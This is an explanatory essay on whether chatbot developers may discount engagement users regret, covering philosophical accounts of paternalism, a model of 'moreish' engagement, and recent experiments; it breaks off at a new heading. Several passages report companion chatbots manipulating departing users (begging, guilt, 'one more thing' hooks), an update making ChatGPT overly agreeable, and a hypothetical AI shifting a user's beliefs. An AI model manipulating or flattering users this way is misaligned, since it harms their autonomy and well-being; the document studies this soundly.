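# Paternalism and user autonomy when chatbot developers discount engagement that users regret

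## What it means to override a user's engagement

Paternalism is acting against a person's choice, or without it, for that person's own good. Chatbot developers face a version of the old dispute about paternalism when they decide how to count use that people later wish they had cut short. They record how long people talk to a chatbot and how often they come back, and they can use those records to train a model or choose between two versions of a product. They can treat the regretted use like any other use or give it less weight.

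In an ordinary case, a woman in her thirties talks to a chatbot until two in the morning and comes back every night. Nobody pressures her, and she enjoys most of the conversations, but she tells a friend that she wishes she didn't do it.

### What the developer sees

A user's engagement is the developer's record of when she opens and closes the app, how many messages she sends, whether she returns the next day and whether she still pays for her subscription. *Retention* is the share of users who still return after a given time.

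Some developers have trained directly on such signals. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early experiment at Chai, a platform for chatting with AI characters. The researchers trained three reward models, which are small programs that score a chatbot's possible replies. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each reward model was used with its own group of new users for thirty days, and another group had none. The researchers compared the groups on conversation length, requests for new replies and retention. The share of users who stayed fell exponentially in every group, but more slowly in the groups with a reward model. The woman who stays up until two would have counted as a success on both conversation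 length and retention.

OpenAI would score her differently, giving her credit for coming back every night but not for her three hours of use. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes a return as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, also reported that returning users remained a key success metric at the company.

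Neither company's measures would pick up the remark at lunch. If she had typed the same complaint into the chat, the developer would have it in a transcript, but none of the counts would show it. The counts don't record mood either. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measured what people did after they said goodbye to a chatbot and it tried to keep them, counting seconds, messages and words. The paper suggests that anger may set off a short, intense burst of replies, for instance to correct the chatbot. An angry message adds as much to the message count as a friendly one.

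### Revealed preference, regret and override

To infer the woman's welfare from these counts, a developer has to assume *revealed preference*, a term from economics for the idea that what people choose shows what they want, or what is good for them. A choice can show what someone wants without showing what is good for her. That she opens the app at eleven is decent evidence that she wants to talk then, but much weaker evidence that talking until two does her good.

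In *Libertarian Paternalism*, the economist Thaler and the law professor Sunstein (2003) wrote that they "do not always equate revealed preference with welfare". They argued that people sometimes make choices they would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental capacity and perfect willpower. In one of their examples, researchers showed employees the likely retirement income from three unlabeled portfolios: the one the employee had picked, and two that copied the average and the median choices of colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

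*Regretted engagement* is use that a person chose at the time but later wishes had been less or different. *Endorsed engagement* is use that she still approves of after thinking it over. The length of a session does not determine which kind it is, since she may fully endorse four hours spent on a visa application and regret ten minutes spent asking about a former boyfriend. A good deal of use is probably neither, because people seldom think it over.

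Software can log how often and at what hour someone scrolls, but researchers usually have to ask people how much they regret it. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a seven-day study of social media rather than chatbots, collected people's ratings of how much they regretted their sessions. The researchers then interviewed 16 participants, showed each of them a dashboard of their own use, and asked about the sessions they regretted most and least.

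An *override* is any decision by a developer or regulator to give less than full weight to engagement that a user has chosen. The mildest kind is *discounting*, or counting some engagement for less when training a model or choosing between versions. Stronger measures include reminders to take a break, notifications that stay off until the user turns them on, and fixed time limits. The most severe are removing a feature or withdrawing a model, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4o. A regulator can require many of these steps by law.

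Discounting engagement is mild in that it doesn't remove features or close accounts, but it can still change how the chatbot treats users. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training chatbots, the model writes replies, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. In its account of an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI explained that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behavior. If a developer had been rewarding return visits and then reduced the weight of that signal, the chatbot might talk differently to everyone, including people who don't regret their use.

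### Paternalism

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may still reason with him, persuade him, plead with him or press unwanted advice on him, as long as he makes the final decision. By this standard, a chatbot may tell a user that it is past one in the morning and suggest that she stop. A law that locked her account at midnight for the sake of her sleep would break Mill's principle.

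Mill was writing about legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, and a company that changes its own product is not obviously doing either. Gerald Dworkin's definition reaches further. Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, sets out three conditions under which X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
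- Y has not consented to it;
- X's only reason is a belief that it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

A developer that locks the woman out at midnight, against her wishes and purely for her sake, meets all of these. It is less clear whether discounting the engagement she regrets does. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and therefore leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. The woman likewise has no claim to a chatbot tuned to keep her talking, so a developer that stops tuning it that way may not be interfering with her liberty either.

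Consent is simpler to judge, because the user has never heard of the discount, and for Dworkin a person who is unaware of what someone is doing to her has not consented to it. Many real cases would fail the condition on motive, which requires the developer to act only out of concern for her welfare. A developer may also discount late-night use because it fears lawsuits or because tired customers cancel. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" makes the condition too strict.

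*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, counting interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty. The definition also covers acts that are merely indifferent to her values, preferences or desires. A developer that discounts the evenings she spends with a chatbot for her own good, without trying to find out what she wants from them, comes closer to paternalism under this definition.

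When a regulator intervenes, its rule restricts the company to protect the user. Dworkin calls this *impure* paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes. The ban restricts manufacturers, who might not smoke themselves, for the good of smokers who have accepted the risk. A law against chatbots pleading with departing users to stay would also be impure paternalism, provided the users knew about the pleading and chose the chatbot anyway.

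### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that whether others may override a person's choice depends on how voluntary it is. A choice is fully voluntary when a person makes it with all the relevant facts and without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol, neurotic compulsion and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary, and most choices fall somewhere between the extremes. In an example Feinberg borrowed from Mill, a man starts across an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize him and turn him back, because the man presumably does not want to fall into the river. If the man hears the warning and still wishes to cross, the officer must let him go.

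*Soft paternalism* permits interference with a choice only if the choice is uninformed or not voluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also permits interference with informed, voluntary choices. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's later definition, under which hard paternalism protects competent adults from the consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices and undertakings". Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but the distinction also applies to product design.

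Suppose the woman believes that a human counsellor is typing the replies. A developer that pauses the conversation until she has read a notice that she is talking to software, and lets her continue once she understands, is practising soft paternalism. If she already knows that it is software, knows what time it is, and says that the conversation is worth being tired in the morning, a developer that still ends the session for her own good is practising hard paternalism.

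Feinberg discusses a similar exchange between a doctor and a patient who wants a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes that the drug is safe, the state may side with the doctor, because the patient does not mean to harm himself. Feinberg finds the case much more troublesome if the patient accepts the risk because he expects so much pleasure. He would generally leave that choice to the patient, unless the danger were so out of proportion to the pleasure that it cast doubt on whether the choice was really the patient's. As Arneson reports it, Feinberg's considered view is that a choice must be "voluntary enough", and that the standard is higher when the harm is greater or harder to undo. A choice that leads to the loss of a night's sleep would have to meet a fairly low standard.

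A user can regret a conversation that she chose freely. Whether she chose it voluntarily depends on her state at the time, so it bears directly on the question if she tried to close the app and found that she couldn't. If she says at lunch that she regrets the previous evening's conversation, her remark may be a sign that this happened, or she may simply see the evening differently the next day.

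### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalistic" more loosely. They call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that will make those people better off. It is *libertarian* paternalism if it also leaves them free to choose otherwise. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, insist that people should generally be able to opt out, and they apply the idea to private institutions as well as governments.

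Thaler and Sunstein's standard illustration of libertarian paternalism is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put the food in some order, and she may as well choose one that is good for the customers. Defaults can have large effects. In one company they cite, initial enrolment in a retirement plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer began enrolling workers automatically and let them opt out. A chatbot developer is in something like the director's position, since it has to give each training signal some weight, even if that weight is zero.

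In August 2025, for example, OpenAI began asking users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break, in a message with a "Keep chatting" button. A more intrusive version would follow another of Thaler and Sunstein's suggestions, which is to put desserts in a separate place so that diners have to get up for them. The chatbot might close at one in the morning and reopen as soon as the user asked.

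Dworkin doubts that all such measures are paternalistic. A warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty, and he suggests that "benevolence" would describe the idea just as well. The break reminder is therefore paternalistic by Thaler and Sunstein's definition but probably not by his. He also observes that nudges, as Thaler and Sunstein later called such measures, aim at ends the person already holds. A break reminder does this for a user who wants to be asleep by midnight and keeps failing, but not for one who prefers the chatbot's company to sleep.

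### Whether, by whom and for whom

These definitions don't settle whether a developer should override a user's engagement. A person can accept that a midnight lockout is hard paternalism and still support it, or object to a discount they don't consider paternalistic, perhaps because the developer kept it secret. The case for an override depends on how much good it does, how much it takes away from users who would still choose the same engagement on reflection, and how much weight a user's choice deserves in itself.

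When the woman judges the same evening differently at midnight and at lunch, a separate question is who decides which judgment counts. The developer or a regulator may side with either. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that helps people to live well, contrast "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her longer-term goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. If she switches on a midnight cut-off herself, the developer that enforces it is carrying out her instruction. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a larger role for the developer, in which the chatbot is treated as a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's interests first. Engagement could remain one of the developer's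 goals, but would rank below the user's best interests. The paper acknowledges that such a chatbot may sometimes act differently from what its user says she wants.

The answer may also depend on who the user is. Mill restricted his principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and said that others must protect children even from their own actions. He then asked why society should not also protect adults who are equally incapable of governing themselves. He replied that society has the whole of childhood to make people capable of rational conduct, and should not claim the power to command them afterwards. But developers have begun to treat some adults as a special case. OpenAI wrote that AI can feel more responsive and personal than earlier technologies, especially to people in mental or emotional distress, and that it was building tools to detect signs of such distress. A developer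 that wants to treat these users differently first has to identify them, and it can't tell from a record of someone using a chatbot at two in the morning whether that person is lonely, sixteen or a poor sleeper.

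## How engagement can rise while the user is worse off

A user's sessions can get longer without her getting more out of them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in which a developer can mistake longer use for greater benefit, even if it measures her use accurately and wants only to please her. They had social media in mind, and compared it to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host takes this as a sign of pleasure and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would put it somewhere else.

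### Two selves in one session

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to what is in front of her. *System 2* looks ahead and weighs the whole visit, including the part that system 1 will control. A session is a series of items, which on social media are posts or videos. In a chat, an item could be one message and its reply. Four quantities describe the session:

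- *v*, the value per item, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while she still wants more;
- *W*, the outside option, is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else, such as sleep;
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants another;
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

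If an item doesn't appeal to a user's impulses (system 1), she uses deliberate judgment (system 2) to decide whether to stay, and leaves if she has had enough. She also uses system 2 to decide whether to open the app.

Span and moreishness both lengthen a session. A user with a long visa application to finish has a long span because she wants a lot from the chatbot. Moreishness keeps her in the session after she has what she came for, because she has trouble stopping.

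The session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as system 2 wants more, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these items gives her v but costs her W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). In the second phase she has had enough, and only system 1 keeps her there. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items. She gains nothing from them and loses W on each. Putting the phases together gives:

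Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she stays away, so both figures are zero.

### A worked example

Let W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains half a unit from each, or 2.5 units per visit. The developer then makes a series of changes that raise only moreishness.

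| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Items after she has had enough | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.33 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she no longer visits) |

By the time p reaches 0.7, her sessions are almost 50% longer and she has lost more than 90% of the benefit. At a p of about 0.714, where a session averages 7.5 items, the losses of the second phase cancel the gains of the first. Just above that, she quits entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. A developer watching session length would see it rise steadily until she quit.

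At 0.7, she is worse off than she would be with a less moreish chatbot, but still slightly better off than with none. She could regret the last two or three exchanges of the evening and still endorse the visit as a whole. System 2 avoids anything that would leave her worse off on average, so nobody in the model keeps returning to a product that does them net harm. They would do so only if system 2 misjudged the visits or failed to control them.

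### What session length cannot show

Suppose a developer tests a new version of a chatbot and average session length rises from 5 items to 7.33. An increase in moreishness from 0 to 0.7 would produce that result, but so would an increase in span from 0.8 to about 0.86 with no moreishness. In the second case, the user's utility would have risen from 2.5 to about 3.67. The developer can't tell from session length which change occurred. The reward model that Chai trained to predict whether a conversation would continue would have the same limitation, since both changes make continuing more likely. Giving less weight to all long sessions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would penalise longer span as much as moreishness.

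A longer session can mean lower utility even when system 1 plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging version of a product is not the best one for the user, it either is more moreish than the best one or has a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the worked example, with p held at zero, cutting v to 1.2 and raising q to 0.9 would double the session to ten items and reduce utility from 2.5 to 2. A chatbot that gave out a recipe one step at a time might have this effect.

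The developer in the model wants to maximise its users' utility but can observe only how long they stay. If it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users, it will pick the version with a p of 0.7, mistakenly believing that version is better for them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an altruistic outsider who wrote a browser plug-in would make the same mistake if the plug-in ranked content by the user's activity. A company that earns money from longer sessions has a further reason to choose the 0.7 version, and less reason to look for the error.

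Eliminating moreishness could also be a mistake. A funny or affectionate reply may be harder to walk away from and also more valuable. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.86, where engagement is highest. Up to p = 0.5, a developer that maximised engagement would benefit the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a reliable guide if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value.

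To find out whether its own product meets those conditions, a developer needs other information, such as how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Rising moreishness drives away the people with the best alternative uses of their time, while the remaining users' sessions get longer.

Return visits may be more informative than time spent. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) proposed a model in which each session makes later visits more likely, but the pull of a tempting session fades quickly while the effect of a useful one lasts. They proved that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects, and demonstrated the method on synthetic data. This gives some support to OpenAI's practice of tracking returns rather than time spent. But the method assumes that impulsive effects fade faster, and Agarwal and colleagues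 leave out long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person may keep coming back regardless of how recent visits went. That makes the assumption hard to rely on for someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year.

### Why system 2 counts as the user

Every utility figure so far has been for system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones and system 1's as an obstacle to them. They stipulate this without trying to prove it, and their main result depends on it.

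Suppose that system 1's pleasure counted too, and that each item in the second phase was worth 1.2 to the user. She would gain 0.2 from each of those items instead of losing 1. With p at 0.7, her total would be about 2.97 rather than 0.17, and longer sessions would again mean a happier user. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases, so data about her sessions can't settle the moral question of whether the reflective self has the authority to disown what the impulsive self enjoys.

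### From feeds to conversations

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extended the model to users who try to steer an algorithm over many interactions, and applied it to chatbots. In one example, a therapy chatbot has an affirming mode that validates the user's feelings and prolongs the conversation, but may delay her progress. System 2 decides whether to talk to the chatbot in that mode, and system 1 determines for how long. If she wants a different mode, she has to turn down the affirming one when the chatbot offers it and give up some comfort now.

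Shirali shows that if enough other users really do prefer the affirming mode, a user who is better off with another mode will refuse the affirming one only if she plans far enough ahead. Suppose the better mode is worth 1 to her and the affirming mode 0.8. Unless she looks more than five interactions ahead, she accepts the affirming mode every time and the algorithm keeps supplying it. A button that lets her object with little effort reduces how far ahead she has to look. If the affirming mode holds her twice as long and the click takes almost no effort, the threshold drops from five interactions to three. The button helps her get what she wants without the developer having to decide what that is.

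Conversations could also be less moreish than feeds, because a chatbot's user usually has to write something to continue, while a feed can play the next video by itself. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, although a tempting preview can set it off again. A chatbot's equivalent of a preview is a reply that hints at something to come.

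*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tests such a hook in an experiment where 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the chatbot replied with a plain goodbye and 3.60 when it replied that it wanted to say one more thing. Enjoyment did not account for the difference. This looks much like the second phase of the model, with the goodbye as its starting point.

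The match is imperfect, however. The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so their goodbyes don't show that they had had enough, and system 2 might well approve of satisfying their curiosity. Other people stayed on out of politeness, which is different from craving one more item. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that among 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, 42.8 percent contained polite replies, and in 75.4 percent the user repeated that they intended to leave.

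A chatbot also writes its replies for one person. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host could engineer chips precisely enough to maximise a guest's consumption, but that platforms come close by selecting from an immense stock of content. A chatbot can tailor its replies without such a stock. The same style of reply might have a moreishness of 0.2 for one user and 0.7 for another, and a chatbot that adapts to each user could drift towards whatever keeps that user talking.

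On the other hand, a user can tell a chatbot what she wants, for instance by asking for a short answer or for help getting to bed by midnight. Developers may make little use of this. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that developers train them mostly on short-term preference signals, so a response succeeds if the user endorses it at the end of a turn. It recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret. A thumbs-up at one in the morning has much the same weakness as another message sent at that hour, since either may come from impulsive, system 1 thinking.

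The mathematics also assumes that items are independent, with the same p, q and v throughout a session. This is a tolerable simplification for a feed, because one session uses up very little of the available content, but in a conversation each reply depends on the ones before it. A user may chat idly for an hour before she mentions what is worrying her, and the most valuable part of the session then comes after she seemed to have had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues get similar results when the value of items declines steadily instead of stopping at a random point, but the items still don't build on one another. The formulas therefore probably don't give the right lengths or utilities for conversations, but the underlying mechanism requires only that people sometimes carry on after they would rather have stopped.

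### When attachment changes the user

Attachment to a chatbot is a more serious difficulty for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which treats the user as fixed. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes the value of later consumption. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a relationship with an AI system shapes the user's preferences as it develops, so a developer trying to satisfy those preferences faces a "non-stationary target". They also describe a possible cycle in which lonely people become more attached to a chatbot and their human relationships suffer further.

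In the model, such a cycle would lower W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The user with a p of 0.7 gains 0.17 from each visit when W is 1. If she loses touch with her friends and W falls to 0.5, her gain per visit rises to 3.83, and the point at which she would quit moves from 0.71 to 0.91. Her calculated gain is larger only because her evenings without the chatbot have become worse.

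Attachment may also weaken system 2's control over visits. In the model, a user who has quit stays away unless the product or her alternatives change. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of AI companions and behavioural addiction, used a language model to look for signs of addiction, including relapse, in people's accounts of their use. The instructions to the language model include a first-person remark about reinstalling the app soon after trying to quit. If this is common, system 1 sometimes influences whether a user opens the app, as well as how long she stays.

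Finally, the relationship may change what system 2 itself values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if an AI system turned him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one +100 by his new ones. A system that maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him.

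Holding the system to a person's original preferences can also leave that person worse off. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot trained on what a user named Charlie wants at first may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. A user might want her evenings free for friends, then sincerely prefer a companion chatbot after a year of using it. She would have had two different reflective selves, but the model has a single v, so the developer would have to choose which self sets it.

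## Evidence that people return to chatbots that do them little good

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments that bear on whether people keep using chatbots that do them little good. The results are easier to interpret using a distinction from the psychology of addiction between *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette that she hardly enjoys.

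People can want something without much liking it, yet neither be harmed by it nor regret it. A person may want to finish her tax return, get no pleasure from it and be better off for having done it. A developer therefore needs evidence of harm if it discounts engagement because it hurts users, and evidence of regret if it does so because users themselves reject it on reflection. None of the main experiments asked participants whether they regretted their time with a chatbot, so the evidence of regret is indirect.

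### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting separately. They trained a *steering vector* for Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations as it produces a reply. Adding the vector made the chatbot more relationship-seeking, with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the replies cold and formal.

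A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to drop it. In simulated conversations, requests to change style moved models given such an instruction by about four points on a ten-point scale, but moved a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from coldest to warmest. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without access to earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and, about a month later, answered further questions.

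After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by only about three points over the month, and the rest came from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ.

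Wanting, by contrast, rose over the month. Each week, participants rated their agreement that they felt sad their conversations were finished. Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, somewhat faster with the warm versions, and mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The warm versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, though a single conversation did not have this effect. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell over the weeks, and it fell faster with the warm versions, although it remained higher on average.

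Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45.2 percent. For 23.0 percent, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The estimate was one more in every 11 for emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with political conversations with a cold one. The sorting depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point falls into the same group as someone who became distraught.

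The trial also measured harm and benefit directly, with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. After a month, people with warm chatbots had the same emotional health as people with cold ones, and their social health was not detectably different. The margins of error rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but that advantage also shrank.

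People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy group had better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group was about the same as them. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that participants could have spent better. However, the researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

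The trial does not show that people return of their own accord, because the researchers paid participants £12 an hour and a bonus for completing each week. It measured wanting mostly through questionnaires, and it is normal to feel sad when a pleasant month is over. People who say they intend to seek AI companionship are giving a considered answer, at a time when no chatbot is tempting them to stay. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that intention looks more like a system 2 preference than a system 1 impulse. If the warm chatbots created the preference, the case resembles Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories more than eating a bowl of chips.

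The one behavioural test of attachment gave a mixed result. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, and on average warm and cold did not differ. The nearest measure of regret was whether participants had enjoyed the study, and 93.2 percent agreed that they had. This counts against regret, but people can enjoy a paid study without endorsing half an hour a week with a chatbot.

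The results on liking may matter most to developers, who typically train on preferences that people express after a single interaction, when warmth had its largest advantage. They could correct for this by giving more weight to what the same users think after several weeks. That would reduce the reward for warmth, but it would hardly be paternalistic, because developers would still be following users' own ratings. The correction could affect products now in use. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 was moderately warm, somewhat below the level at which their participants' attachment peaked.

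### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced two studies in which people had more say in how long they talked to ChatGPT (*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*). One was a randomised trial, and the other examined the records of ordinary users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. The researchers gave some participants a personal topic each day and others an impersonal one, and let the rest choose. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, 981 finished. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the results describe a group more willing than most to return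 to it.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could have come from the season or the holidays. A clearer pattern was that people who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT finished lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for participants' earlier scores. *Emotional dependence* means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it, and *problematic use* means excessive or compulsive use that harms the person's life.

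These are measures of harm, or close to it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how far to go beyond the daily minimum. Random assignment therefore can't show whether long conversations made people lonelier or people who were becoming lonelier talked for longer.

In Fang and colleagues' randomized experiment, people assigned the engaging voice talked the most, at 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Yet at the same amount of daily use, they reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people assigned text. The design that produced the most engagement was therefore not the one most closely associated with harm. This evidence is weakened because the voice affected how long people talked, so holding time constant gives up some of the protection of random assignment. The advantages of voice also faded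 with longer use, especially for the neutral voice.

To study ordinary users, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. They then focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of these users, such content typically appeared in fewer than one in a hundred conversations. It appeared regularly among the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. Over time, its frequency stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a small group.

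The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Phang and colleagues say they know too little about the users' lives to explain why emotional use grew for some. For example, a person may start confiding in a chatbot because its replies have changed or because she has just been divorced.

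The study did not measure whether users wished to use ChatGPT less. Most people who talked to ChatGPT far more than average still showed few signs of emotional use, so a general discount on heavy use would be too broad. If developers discounted long sessions, they would also give these people's conversations less weight. The trial's questionnaire on problematic use comes closer to measuring regret, because it covers use that a person has trouble controlling. But people may be glad of a habit they find hard to control, or later regret the time they spent on one they could control.

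### Staying after saying goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* offers the clearest evidence that a chatbot can keep people in a conversation without increasing their enjoyment. Participants whose chatbot answered their goodbye by hinting at "one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a plain farewell. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed. Addiction researchers would call this wanting without liking, though here it lasted less than two minutes on average.

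*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* measured how often six popular companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and classified them by hand. The share that tried to keep the user from leaving was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent, although the paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 43. None of the replies from Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness companion, did this. The audit can't establish whether developers built in these tactics or the models learned them in training, but Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

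The tactics also had different effects on staying and returning. Participants in the chat experiment received one of six replies to their goodbye. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imagined exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
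| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Remarks that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral farewell. Three of them also made people significantly more inclined to give up the app: grabbing the user's arm, begging, and complaining of not getting an answer. A developer that measured return visits might therefore drop these three because they were bad for business, without any concern for users' welfare. It would have no such reason to drop the hint that the chatbot had more to say, which kept people the longest and made readers no more inclined to leave the app. Readers did recognise the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

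The experiments did not measure lasting harm or regret. But many of the users who stayed kept writing while repeating that they wanted to go, so a developer can see the conflict between their stated choice and their behaviour without waiting for them to look back on the conversation. If the developer trains the chatbot to accept a goodbye, it is following the choice the user has just stated, and the charge of paternalism is weak. The case is harder when a user says goodbye, becomes curious and happily chats for another hour, because she may have changed her mind.

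### Answers that people prefer and trust

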